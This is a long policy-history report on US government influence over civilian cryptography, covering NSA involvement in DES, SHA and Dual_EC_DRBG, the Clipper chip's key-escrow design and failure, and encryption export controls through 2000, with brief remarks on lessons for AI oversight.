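In 2007 the two cases looked much alike to outsiders. In both, an intelligence agency had given NIST numbers that NIST then published and nobody would explain. The silence probably concealed a backdoor in one case, but there seems to have been nothing to conceal in the other.

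Both cases hurt NIST. Because of Dual_EC_DRBG, it had to withdraw a standard, spent several years on repair work and lost much of its reputation for independence. The NSA lost credibility too. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization declined to adopt two NSA-designed ciphers, Simon and Speck, after experts from allied countries said they did not trust the agency. The dispute over the curves did less damage because the curves were sound and, as Anthropic notes, most researchers already trusted them. Valsorda still thinks the speculation harmed confidence in robust systems, and he now recommends the NIST curves over their main rival, one of Bernstein's designs. He adds that the vindication came just as engineers were preparing to replace both kinds of curve with methods that can resist quantum computers.

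By the time the question of how the numbers were generated became urgent, the NSA may not have been able to answer it. Solinas remembered the wrong method, and a search of the archives found nothing. A paragraph about drand48 and the clock in the 2000 standard would have prevented a quarter of a century of rumor without disclosing any intelligence secret. A standards body can require such an explanation before it accepts the numbers.

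### What the NSA's help was worth

None of this means that NIST should have worked alone. In the 1970s the Bureau of Standards could not have judged a modern cipher without the NSA, and the agency improved DES while also weakening it.

The design IBM originally submitted for DES had a 128-bit key. The final version of 1977 had a 56-bit key and revised S-boxes, the tables that do the scrambling. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack, differential cryptanalysis, and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that IBM had known about the attack since 1974, had built the tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA.

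The NSA's share of the credit is uncertain because Coppersmith attributes the design work to IBM. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the agency had indirectly assisted with the tables. At the least, the NSA examined and approved a strong design, and it was right that the tables were sound when outsiders were suspicious.

The same Senate inquiry found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key would be enough for DES. Each bit removed from a key halves the work of trying every possibility, so going from 128 bits to 56 cut that work by a factor of 2^72. In January 1999 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a DES message in less than a day with a specially built machine and a network of volunteers' computers. Banisar thinks that DES would have lasted at least another twenty years with the longer key. A cipher that resisted other attacks but could eventually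 be broken by trying every key would have suited the NSA, which had the largest computers and the conflicting missions of protecting communications and intercepting them.

The NSA gave better advice on SHA, the hash function it designed for use with digital signatures. NIST published the function in 1993. The NSA soon reported an unspecified flaw and asked for a small change. NIST took the warning on trust and made the change in 1995. Three years later two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, showed that the warning was correct by publishing an attack that worked much better against the original than against the repaired version.

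The balance between the NSA's missions also shifted. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) argues that after the Cold War, in an "untrumpeted" change, helping companies secure their communications became a national security priority. Dual_EC_DRBG dates from the same period, so helping companies was at most half of the agency's policy.

NIST found a better way to use the NSA when it replaced DES. It held an open international competition from 1997 to 2000, published all the candidates and invited cryptographers worldwide to attack them. The NSA contributed analysis, but two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed the winner, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard. The NSA approved it for classified information in 2003. A security agency is much less dangerous as an adviser whose work outsiders can check than as the writer of the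 standard, but those outsiders need enough expertise to check it. For the most capable AI models, they would also need access to the models.

### The four predictions

Agencies' positions mostly followed their missions. The NSA tried to limit public encryption under presidents of both parties from Carter to Clinton, which is hard to explain by presidential choice alone. NIST fits this pattern less well. Kammer, who worked for the same civilian body throughout, criticized the wide reach of the 1986 directive, signed the memorandum in 1989 and defended the partnership to Congress in 1994. Staff preferences seem to follow an agency's mission, but what its leaders will accept seems to depend on how much the agency relies on others.

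The fight over who leads and who signs came first, and it was at least as hard as the fight over any algorithm. The prediction about losers was the most accurate. Congress took the NSA's authority away by statute, but the agency recovered much of it within about fourteen months through a working group. The record on publication is mixed. The NSA published very little, as expected, but NIST, which was supposed to depend on public trust, kept the working group's disputes private until a lawsuit made them public.

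## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones, and said that the government would be able to decrypt the calls. The NSA had designed the chip around key escrow, in which someone holds a copy of each encryption key so that the government can obtain it with legal authority. NIST made the design a federal standard in February 1994. Few people bought the chip, and the administration spent the next three years promoting less restrictive versions.

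### What each agency wanted

The FBI wanted its wiretaps to stay useful. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by Jarvis and Martin, quotes a classified 1992 FBI report warning that unregulated encryption would give criminals an "electronic sanctuary". The bureau wanted to prohibit any encryption that police could not decrypt in real time.

The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign communications and worried more about large companies than hobbyists. Stewart Baker, its general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency would have accepted any amount of encryption from small firms if large ones had stayed out, because small firms would make mistakes it could exploit. But the NSA also had a protective mission, so it could not simply oppose encryption. Clinton Brooks, the NSA official who claimed credit for Reagan's 1984 directive, told Washington Technology for *White House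 Wants a Clipper Alternative* (1994) that it would be irresponsible for the government to promote a secure technique that could shelter criminals.

The Commerce Department had to protect American companies' sales at home and abroad, and NIST needed standards that engineers would adopt. A few years earlier, NIST had required that its public-key algorithms be public, unclassified and usable in both hardware and software, and Clipper met none of these conditions.

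The White House wanted a compromise. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials saw three choices: do nothing and lose wiretaps, promote weak encryption that left businesses exposed, or promote strong encryption with escrowed keys. Baker recalled Vice President Al Gore saying that escrow "elegantly addresses the issue" and that every other option required unsatisfying compromises.

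### From the 1992 papers to the announcement

The plan began under President George H. W. Bush, who in January 1992 approved a strategy from his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft. Scowcroft recorded the decision in a secret memorandum, *Legislative Strategy for Digital Telephony*, which became public in 1996. The Justice Department would first seek a law to keep digital telephone networks open to wiretaps. The agencies would then take up encryption "in about a year", using success on telephones as a "beachhead".

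In mid-1992 AT&T finished testing a portable device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES. It was easier to use than similar products and cost about half as much, according to the FBI's *Clipper Encryption* (1993), a briefing paper for the White House. That November, Attorney General William Barr recused himself and left the FBI's director to deal with AT&T. The director concluded that the device could provide outstanding encryption if AT&T modified it to use Clipper.

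The key escrow technology was nearly ready. In written answers to a Senate subcommittee, NIST (1994) said that the NSA had been developing it for about five years, at the request of law enforcement and after discussions with NIST. That puts the start around the time of the two agencies' 1989 memorandum. The National Research Council adds that Clipper came entirely from Capstone, an older NSA project for protecting computer data. As Allison's Model II would predict, the agencies offered the new president something the NSA already knew how to build.

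On January 26, 1993, six days after Clinton's inauguration, the FBI's James Kallstrom briefed George Tenet, who handled intelligence programs at the National Security Council. In February the FBI sent Tenet two papers. The second, the FBI's *Encryption* (1993), came from a working group of the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department. The Commerce Department was not part of the group, although it would have to issue any civilian standard.

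The working group believed that a technical solution would succeed only if the government made it compulsory, according to EPIC, which obtained the papers in 1995. EPIC was campaigning against Clipper, but it quoted the agencies' own text. On April 16, 1993, the White House announced a voluntary program, without the law that the agencies thought the chip needed.

NIST at first left open whether the Clipper chip would become compulsory. In a May 1993 reply, reproduced in the mailing-list post *Third time's the charm* (1993), it said there were no current plans for legislation but that a policy review might examine the option. By February 1994 the administration had promised not to propose any new law limiting the use of encryption.

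### How the chip worked

Clipper used a classified NSA cipher called Skipjack. Its keys were 80 bits long, against 56 for DES, so an attacker trying every key would face about 17 million times as many. The system worked as follows:

1. The factory gave each chip a serial number, a "unit key" of its own, and a "family key" that all the chips shared.
2. The unit key came from two components. NIST held one of them, and an office in the Treasury Department held the other.
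3. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new "session key", and Skipjack used it to encrypt the conversation.
4. The chip also transmitted a Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the session key, encrypted with the unit key, along with the serial number. The chip encrypted the whole field with the family key.
5. Police with a wiretap order used a device containing the family key to open the field and read the serial number.
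6. They presented the serial number and proof of their legal authority to NIST and the Treasury, which each released a component.
7. The police combined the components into the unit key, recovered the session key and decrypted both sides of the call.

Each component was a full 80 bits long, so an employee who stole one would have learned nothing about the unit key. If the designers had cut the key in half, a thief with one half would have had only 40 bits left to guess.

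Skipjack had to stay secret for the escrow to work. If NIST had published it, other companies could have sold telephones with the same strong cipher and no access for the police. Ordinary software was also unsuitable because users can copy and alter it, so the cipher had to be inside a chip that resisted dismantling. One estimate was that specialized laboratories could defeat the chip's protection in one to four years by spending $1 million to $4 million, which a foreign intelligence service could probably have afforded.

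The unit key could never change, so once police had it, they could technically decrypt any call the telephone had made or would make. As a safeguard, they had to certify that they had stopped using the key when their authority ended, and in the prototype device an operator had to turn off access by hand.

### A secret cipher in a public standard

Under the Computer Security Act, the proposal had to come from NIST, which published it in July 1993. NIST received 320 comments, 22 from government organizations, 22 from industry and 276 from individuals. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports that nearly all the industry and individual comments opposed the standard. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) counts only two favorable comments. If that count is right, at least 20 of the 22 government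 organizations did not endorse the standard.

| Objection | Industry (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| The government had not said how escrow would operate | 19 | 213 |
| The cipher was secret | 15 | 193 |
| Escrow might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| The standard came before the wider policy decisions | 8 | 181 |
| It would hurt American companies in foreign markets | 8 | 28 |
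| It might be a first step toward banning other encryption | 5 | 200 |

The individual comments are not a fair sample of opinion, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected 225 of the submissions by email and most of these repeated its arguments. The industry comments are harder to dismiss, since they came from large computer companies and trade associations as well as smaller firms. Seven government organizations also complained about the missing details.

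NIST answered the main objections by defining its job narrowly. The attorney general would choose the escrow agents and review the procedures for releasing keys, so NIST treated these matters as outside the standard. On privacy, it cited the Justice Department's assurance that the system respected it. NIST also said that escrow required the cipher to be secret. The most important parts of the document open to public comment were thus either classified or another department's responsibility. NIST did accept some technical suggestions, including one from an individual who wanted the text to require two independent key components.

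Commerce approved the standard, FIPS 185, in February 1994. Kammer, again NIST's deputy director, acknowledged in the agency's announcement that the "vast majority" of comments were negative, but said that many reflected misunderstanding or disbelief about whether the program was voluntary. Even federal agencies did not have to use the standard. Its main legal effect was to let them buy escrowed telephones without formally waiving DES, which NIST had recently reaffirmed. Companies that had invested in DES could therefore keep selling to the government.

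NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The annual figure was more than twice what NIST's entire computer-security program cost in 1993.

### Few buyers

Officials hoped that federal purchases would establish Clipper in the private market, as earlier purchases had helped to establish DES. By early 1996, AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 telephones in the line that included Clipper, and many of these may not have contained the chip. One model, sold mostly to the government, used only Clipper; two used only AT&T's own ciphers; and one used both. According to the National Research Council, AT&T did not hide its use of Clipper, but did not feature it in its product literature.

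In March 1994, a CNN/*Time* poll found that 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip. Sales were already weak when Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw later that year in the system's provision for law-enforcement access. The design lost much of its remaining credibility as a result.

Escrow had better prospects inside the military because the Defense Department could order its staff to use it, whereas Clipper's civilian customers had a choice. The NSA invited bids for 750,000 Fortezza cards, which plugged into computers and contained Capstone, a chip with the same cipher and escrow agents as Clipper. The Defense Department wanted the cards for a messaging network that it expected to serve up to two million users by 2005.

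FIPS 185 remained a federal standard until October 2015. According to the Federal Register, one industry organization commented on the government's proposal to withdraw it and supported the withdrawal.

### Softer versions of escrow

By July 1994 the White House was looking for an alternative to Clipper, and some of the likely suppliers were also critics. In May, Stephen Walker of Trusted Information Systems, who was then serving on NIST's working group on escrow software, had told Congress that he opposed escrow as the administration proposed it (Walker 1994). By January 1995 his company had published its own commercial escrow design.

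In that design, the user's software encrypted each session key so that only a private "data recovery center" could decrypt it, and attached the result to the message. The center never held the user's keys. If police had a court order, or a customer had lost a key, the center decrypted the attachment and handed over the session key for that message. A business might want this system for recovering its own files, but had no such reason to want Clipper.

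In 1995 the administration took up the idea of letting private organizations hold the keys. Its draft criteria allowed software with a published cipher if government-certified agents held the keys. The software could not work until its key was in escrow, and it could not communicate with products whose escrow feature had been disabled. In return, companies would get easier export rules. But the criteria limited keys to 64 bits, compared with Clipper's 80, so an attacker would have 1/65,536 as many keys to try.

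In July 1996 the White House announced another version, which it called "key recovery". Trusted private parties would hold the keys, and companies could recover their own. That October, eleven companies formed an alliance to develop such products in exchange for temporary export concessions, and more than fifty eventually joined. Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA Data Security, was in the alliance, but in September 1997 he wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". The policy faded out around the end of 1997.

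### Why it failed

Jarvis and Martin wanted to know which of several pressures had ended the policy. They requested 55 interviews. Just over 20 percent of those requests were accepted, and their list names eleven interviewees. They concluded that industry's fear for its global growth was decisive. Companies argued that foreign customers would not buy products the American government could open, so the United States would lose the market to foreign suppliers.

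The best evidence for this conclusion comes from Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's interagency committee on encryption from 1993 to 1997. He called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor" and said the committee could hear its arguments more easily than those about privacy. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export administration, thought there was no single cause but considered industry's resistance important. Richard George of the NSA disagreed and gave more weight to court rulings and public anger over privacy.

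Baker agreed that industry's argument had been powerful but doubted that anyone had examined it closely. He suggested that a company could have sold escrowed products in Turkey and left the keys there, under the control of Turkish courts. But the NSA was in no position to make the case, because "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

The interviews took place more than twenty years after the events, and most people approached did not take part. None of the eleven interviewees had been a member of Congress or an FBI official, although one had worked as a lawyer for a House committee and another had advised the FBI. A study based on their recollections could easily underestimate Congress's role.

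Pednekar-Magal and Shields argued in 2003 that Congress played a larger role. In Jarvis and Martin's summary of that argument, the White House knew that if it did not withdraw Clipper, Congress would end it by passing the SAFE bill, which would have loosened controls on encryption. In this account, support from foreign governments might have changed Congress's mind. Jarvis and Martin reply that their interviewees attached little importance to Congress and that SAFE was not certain to pass.

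The two accounts overlap. Industry did much of its lobbying in Congress, and its warning about foreign sales became more convincing when foreign governments refused to cooperate. In 1997 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, declined to endorse escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. Jarvis and Martin themselves say these decisions ended any hope of an international agreement that could have protected American sales. Foreign refusal, industry pressure and the threat from Congress were probably steps in one process, and eleven interviews cannot show which step was indispensable.

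SAFE, the OECD's decision and the European report also came too late to explain the original chip's failure. All three date from 1997, when Clipper had already been on sale for several years with few buyers. In the 1993 comments, 19 of the 22 industry organizations complained about missing details and 15 about the secret cipher, but only 8 mentioned foreign sales. Companies had less reason to discuss exports because the proposal was for a domestic federal standard, but they still seem to have disliked the product itself.

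Foley (2019) says in *Regulating Contested Reality* that industry leaders supported Clipper, citing companies that agreed to make or sell compatible products. AT&T was certainly one of these, but it was also among the 26 companies whose trade association criticized the plan's economic viability in May 1993.

The simplest explanation for the chip's failure is that it was voluntary. The FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department had said before the announcement that it would have to be compulsory to work. People who feared a wiretap did not have to buy a Clipper telephone, and those who owned one could still encrypt a message with DES first. NIST told the Senate that police would discover this only after decrypting the Clipper layer.

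### What missions explain

The agencies' missions explain why Clipper was proposed better than they explain what happened to it. The FBI asked for guaranteed access under both Bush and Clinton, and under two directors, William Sessions and Louis Freeh, before encryption had caused much difficulty. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and was Clipper's best-known academic defender, later said that the bureau had not been having "all that much trouble" with encryption. Krasner's emphasis on the president does not fit the proposal's origins well, because Clinton, though from a different party than Bush, adopted the plan within three months of taking office.

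The NSA's motive is less obvious. Officials told the National Research Council that Clipper was largely irrelevant to foreign intelligence. Foreign governments were unlikely to buy a telephone that Washington could openly decrypt, and obtaining keys one at a time would be slow. But officials had reasons to play down the connection. Gilmore, an activist who had sued for records on Clipper, found declassified Defense Department papers showing that the government had deliberately left the "national security community" out of its public statements (Gilmore 1993). The NSA would also have benefited if escrowed telephones had displaced products that gave the government no access.

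NIST approved a secret cipher over nearly unanimous objections from outside the government, which is not what its mission would predict. The president's decision and NIST's dependence on the NSA better explain the approval. When Senator Patty Murray, who had downloaded an Austrian DES program in her Senate office, asked how export controls kept such software from criminals, NIST referred the question to the NSA.

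The security agencies could still slow the retreat. Bidzos recalled that Clinton told him at a fundraiser in late 1997 that industry had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all telling the president to be very careful.

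## Encryption export controls, 1992 to 2000

Export licensing was probably the most effective tool the security agencies had against civilian encryption in the 1990s. Buying a Clipper telephone was voluntary, but American companies needed the government's permission to sell strong encryption abroad. The licensing rules also weakened products sold inside the United States, although no law limited encryption there. The Clinton administration moved civilian encryption licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996 and lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

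### State signed, the NSA reviewed

The State Department controlled American arms exports through the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department controlled exports of goods with both civilian and military uses through the Commerce Control List. Until 1983, every encryption product counted as a munition. State then let Commerce take over some kinds, such as products that only checked a user's identity or protected bank transactions. A product that kept ordinary messages secret usually stayed on the Munitions List unless its encryption was weak.

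The State Department issued the export licenses, but on encryption it relied mainly on the NSA's advice, as Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). Diffie had helped invent public-key encryption, and both he and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules.

According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of its report on cryptography, companies usually went to the NSA before applying for an export license. NSA staff examined the product and negotiated changes, and only then did the company file a formal application. The decision then took a few weeks at most, because the company and the NSA had already settled their main disagreements.

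Security officials told the Council that the government approved nearly all applications, and quickly. Companies replied that they had never applied to export some products, because officials had told them informally that they would be refused. Both accounts could be true, because the official figures left out the abandoned products and the months of negotiation. Officials also called their relations with companies fairly harmonious, but several companies would give the Council evidence only in confidence, because they feared that open criticism would hurt their next application.

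A company that was refused a license might never learn the reason, which could be classified, and no independent body heard appeals. Even harmless changes were slow. In February 1994 the administration promised to let Americans carry encryption software abroad for their own use without a license, but the State Department took two years to issue the rule.

### What 40 bits meant

In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed that products using either of two approved ciphers, with keys no longer than 40 bits, would get streamlined export approval. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2^40 possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. Each additional bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find by trying every key.

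In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, longer keys would have been far out of reach:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Export treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | Streamlined from 1992 |
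| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years | Eased in 1997 for companies that pledged key recovery, and in 1998 for others |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^25 years | Mostly free from January 2000, after one review |

An attacker with many computers could break a 40-bit key much faster. By January 1997 the record was three and a half hours, according to the 2001 Congressional Research Service report *Encryption Technology*.

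The 40-bit limit was too low to protect companies' secrets, but the NSA also had reason to dislike it. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If even a few percent of the world's messages had used 40-bit keys, the equipment could not have sorted them in time. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

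### How an export rule weakened products at home

American computer companies made about half their sales abroad. Writing one version with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for foreigners would have cost relatively little in extra programming, but marketing and supporting both cost much more. The two versions also had to work together, and foreign customers would have noticed that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold everyone a single version that would pass export review.

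Netscape made two versions of its browser, which was among the most popular of the time. The boxed version for North America could use 128-bit keys. The internet version was limited to exportable encryption because foreigners could download it, but far more Americans used it than the boxed version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the Council expected that many would not.

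The FBI told the Council in December 1995 that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption within the United States. The bureau stood to benefit from such a slowdown. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Clinton administration deliberately used export controls to influence the domestic market.

No one knew how much the export controls cost the industry. The National Research Council found that plausible estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. Neither the companies that said the controls were ruining them nor the officials who said the harm was small could prove their case.

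### The National Research Council's report

Congress had asked for the National Research Council's study, which appeared in May 1996. Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, led a committee of 16 that included Ann Caracristi, a retired deputy director of the NSA, according to Nextgov's *NRC report urges shift in info security policies* (1996). Critics of the administration expected the committee to support the administration's policy because so many members had worked for the government.

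Thirteen of the 16 committee members had security clearances and could see the classified evidence. They concluded that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably well without it, because the secrets mattered to particular operations and not to the broad choices. There is usually no evidence on whether officials who say "if you knew what we know" would persuade an outsider who did know. This case is about the best evidence available, and in it the officials persuaded the outsiders only in part.

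The committee agreed with the security agencies that export controls had slowed the spread of encryption. American products dominated the world market, and very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software. But it thought that widespread encryption was inevitable and that the controls could only buy time. The Council recommended that:

- no law should ban any form of encryption inside the United States;
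- the government should relax export controls step by step, without abolishing them;
- companies should be able to export products with 56-bit DES easily, and the limit should rise as computers improved.

In return, exporters would give the government full technical specifications, including source code if necessary, under a promise of confidentiality. The NSA would have lost some of its power to block products but still been able to see how they worked.

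The committee was too optimistic about DES, which it expected to be good enough for most purposes for another decade. Less than three years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a DES message in under a day.

### Commerce gets the licenses

On November 15, 1996, the White House issued Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), and a memorandum to the agencies, *Encryption Export Policy* (1996). They moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Control List, while encryption designed for military use stayed with the State Department. Encryption did not get the same treatment as other goods on the list, so the change was less of a victory for Commerce and exporters than it appeared.

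| | Munitions List | Ordinary goods on the Commerce list | Civilian encryption after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before export | Required | Usually not needed | Case by case at first, for every destination |
| Similar products on sale abroad | State may consider them | Commerce must consider them | Commerce may consider them |
| Time limit | None | 90 days, unless the case goes to the president | The same |
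| Departments and agencies with a say | State, with advice from the NSA | Commerce, State, Defense, Energy, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | The same five, plus Justice |

Exporters gained a deadline but lost their best argument, that foreigners could buy the same products elsewhere. Clinton declared that an export could do harm even if similar products were on sale abroad, and that neither courts nor the public could examine the facts about those products without exposing secrets.

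The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, gained the right to review every application to export encryption and a vote in the committees that settled disputes. It had no such role for other goods. The order did not name the NSA, which could act through the Defense Department. The order also allowed the Commerce Department to use the controls to promote key recovery, the latest form of key escrow.

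The memorandum also provided that if Congress passed a new export law, the secretaries of defense and state and the attorney general would judge whether the controls on encryption were still adequate. If they found the controls inadequate, encryption would return to the Munitions List. The commerce secretary, who now ran the licensing, would only receive their advice.

Diffie and Landau add that the State Department staff who had done the work moved to Commerce along with it, which made people suspect that little would change. The order took authority from State but very little from the security agencies, and it gave Justice a vote.

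### Ninety days to the president

Clinton had set out the procedure for disputes over Commerce licenses a year earlier, in Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). It works like a ladder:

1. Commerce has 9 days to send an application to the other departments.
2. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it sends nothing, Commerce treats it as having no objection.
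3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, a working-level group. Its chair, whom the commerce secretary appoints, decides within 14 days.
4. A department that objects has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries decide by majority vote within 11 days.
5. The head of a dissenting department has 5 days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, where cabinet members vote within 11 days.
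6. A department head who still disagrees has 5 days to write to the president.

The steps add up to exactly 90 days, though requests for more information stop the clock.

Under the export licensing procedure, an agency could not get its way by doing nothing, whereas a deadlock under the 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA had stopped NIST's project for as long as it lasted. An appeal to the assistant secretaries also needed the signature of a Senate-confirmed official, and such officials have little time for routine cases. The procedure probably favored Commerce on ordinary applications and the security agencies on the few they cared about most.

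Giving Justice a vote on encryption applications could make it harder for Commerce to win a majority at higher levels of review. When Defense opposed an ordinary application, Commerce needed two of the other three votes. Encryption applications were decided by six votes, so if Justice sided with Defense, Commerce needed all three of the others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA took part without a vote.

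### The 56-bit bargain

The administration announced the transfer to Commerce on October 1, 1996, as part of a larger offer. Commerce put the offer into effect with an interim rule in the Federal Register on December 30. During 1997 and 1998, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

According to the 1997 magazine article *Past, Present, and Future*, the administration originally promised automatic licenses but ended up requiring companies to submit their business and marketing plans for approval and report on their progress every six months.

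Security officials defended the policy in public, which was new for the NSA. In Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (July 1997), the NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, argued that giving too much weight to private interests would let terrorists and criminals have secure communications once available only to advanced militaries. Robert Litt of the Justice Department said that Soviet handlers had told the spy Aldrich Ames to encrypt his files, and that Ramzi Yousef, who plotted to blow up American airliners over Asia, had apparently stored plans in an encrypted file.

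The NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, said that breaking a 56-bit key would take 27 years, far too long to stop an attack. His figure is close to the result of multiplying the record time for a 40-bit key, three and a half hours, by 65,536, the ratio of possible 56-bit keys to possible 40-bit keys. This calculation assumes that nobody would build a better machine or use more computers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation did both within two years. The NSA had good reason to know how fast such attacks were improving.

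In September 1998 the Clinton administration stopped requiring companies to promise key recovery in order to export 56-bit products. By then many customers wanted 128-bit encryption, which cost no more to use.

### Bernstein and the status of source code

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it. In February 1995 he sued the government, arguing that requiring a license to publish violated the First Amendment. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the case and held that source code, the text that programmers write, counts as speech.

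The November 1996 memorandum stated the opposite position, that the government controlled source code because of what the code could do, not because of any information it conveyed. Under the memorandum, putting such code on the internet without adequate precautions against foreign downloads counted as exporting it.

This left the government in the odd position of requiring a license to export source code on a disk without claiming that the same code printed on paper needed one. MIT Press had published the code of PGP, a popular email encryption program, as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it.

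Bernstein won in the district court and then before a panel of the federal appeals court. The appeals court withdrew its opinion in 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. After the rules changed in January 2000, the court declared the case moot at the government's request. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the government could require a license to publish encryption code.

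### SAFE and the new rules

From 1996, members of Congress introduced bills to take much of this discretion away from the executive. The best known was the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act. In 1999 five House committees approved versions of it, splitting along the same lines as the agencies they oversaw. Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations approved bills that loosened the controls, while Armed Services and Intelligence approved much more restrictive ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

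SAFE was on its way to the House floor when Vice President Al Gore announced on September 16, 1999, that the administration would change the rules itself. The new regulations took effect on January 14, 2000:

- Key length mostly stopped mattering, and companies no longer had to offer key recovery.
- A company could export a "retail" product, meaning one that it sold widely and did not customize for each buyer, after a single government review. If it heard nothing for 30 days, it could ship.
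- Companies could sell many other products to private customers abroad but still needed a license to sell them to foreign governments.
- Products for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail.
- Programmers could post freely available source code online if they notified the government.

In July 2000, after European governments had relaxed their own rules, the administration dropped the license requirement for exports to the European Union and several other countries.

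### What changed the policy

Foreign competition does little to explain when the controls were relaxed, since it had already given companies a good argument for years. A June 1999 study counted more than 800 foreign encryption products, but an earlier survey had found 656 in 1997. Many foreign products were also poor. The National Research Council had looked at brochures for several and found a British product that accepted a single-character key.

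Hung's *U.S. export controls on encryption technology*, a 2004 MIT thesis, examines why the controls lasted until 1999 even though foreign products had removed most of their security benefit years earlier. Hung argues that the NSA had "captured" the presidency and the most important congressional committees, a term political scientists usually use for an industry that comes to control its regulator. Hung attributes the NSA's motives to its culture: a preference for secrecy, a habit of placing national security above other values, and a determination to control all cryptology, including civilian work. In this account, an alliance of software companies and civil-liberties groups eventually beat the NSA by lobbying Congress.

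The National Research Council would have disputed the premise, since it found in 1996 that the controls still had a real effect. If it was right, their survival needs less explaining. Capture is also hard to distinguish from persuasion, because a president who is persuaded by the NSA's secret evidence will sign the same orders as one the agency controls.

In *Managing Uncertainty*, a later dissertation, Hung (2008) credits the NSA with more foresight. Hung argues that the agency recognized early that mass-market encryption was inevitable, stopped trying to suppress it, and set out to weaken and slow it, whereas organization theory generally predicts that agencies resist change until a crisis forces it on them. The Council's report supports Hung's argument, because it names delay as a main purpose of the controls and says that senior intelligence officials expected to collect less in the long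 run. But the argument risks counting almost any defeat as a successful delay. It would be more convincing with documents from the time showing how much delay the NSA wanted and what it was prepared to give up afterward.

Diffie and Landau offer another reason why the NSA might have fought less hard by 1999. The government could not easily publicly defend spying on friendly countries, so it talked about terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles. Its proposals then shifted toward what police needed, which was access to one suspect's messages with a court order. Key recovery was little use to the NSA, which wanted to collect foreign messages broadly and secretly.

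The rules of January 2000 fit this explanation well. They kept controls on sales to foreign governments and on equipment for large networks, which are the NSA's main targets, and they let the government review most products before export. The FBI, which had asked for guaranteed access to keys, got nothing. Treating "the security agencies" as one side in the dispute hides this difference.

SAFE, rather than any of these factors, probably explains why the change came in September 1999. Its supporters lacked the votes to override Clinton's promised veto, but a bill that had come through five committees was a serious embarrassment. A regulation also suited the administration better than a statute, because officials could tighten it again later. The Bernstein case gave them a similar reason to act before a court could set a permanent limit. Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon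 Valley's support, which Krasner would have considered more important than anything the agencies did.

Industry pressure, working largely through Congress, is therefore the best explanation for when the government relaxed the controls. The NSA's narrower aims better explain which controls the government kept. The courts mattered most for the rules on source code.

### What it cost the security agencies

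The decision seems to have done little damage to intelligence collection at first. The Cipher Brief, which publishes many former intelligence officers, later described the loss as "minimal". Few people used encryption even when they could, because it was expensive, awkward and slow. The growth of the internet also gave the NSA far more to collect. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the failure to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001. When Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls a few weeks after the attacks, neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him.

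The agencies' warnings may still have been reasonable. Their figures on lost intelligence are secret, and export controls may be one reason so few people used encryption in 2000, since they had kept it out of ordinary software for most of the previous decade. The warnings from around 1997 also concerned what would happen once encryption became automatic, which it had not by 2000.

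## Export licensing of satellites and AI chips

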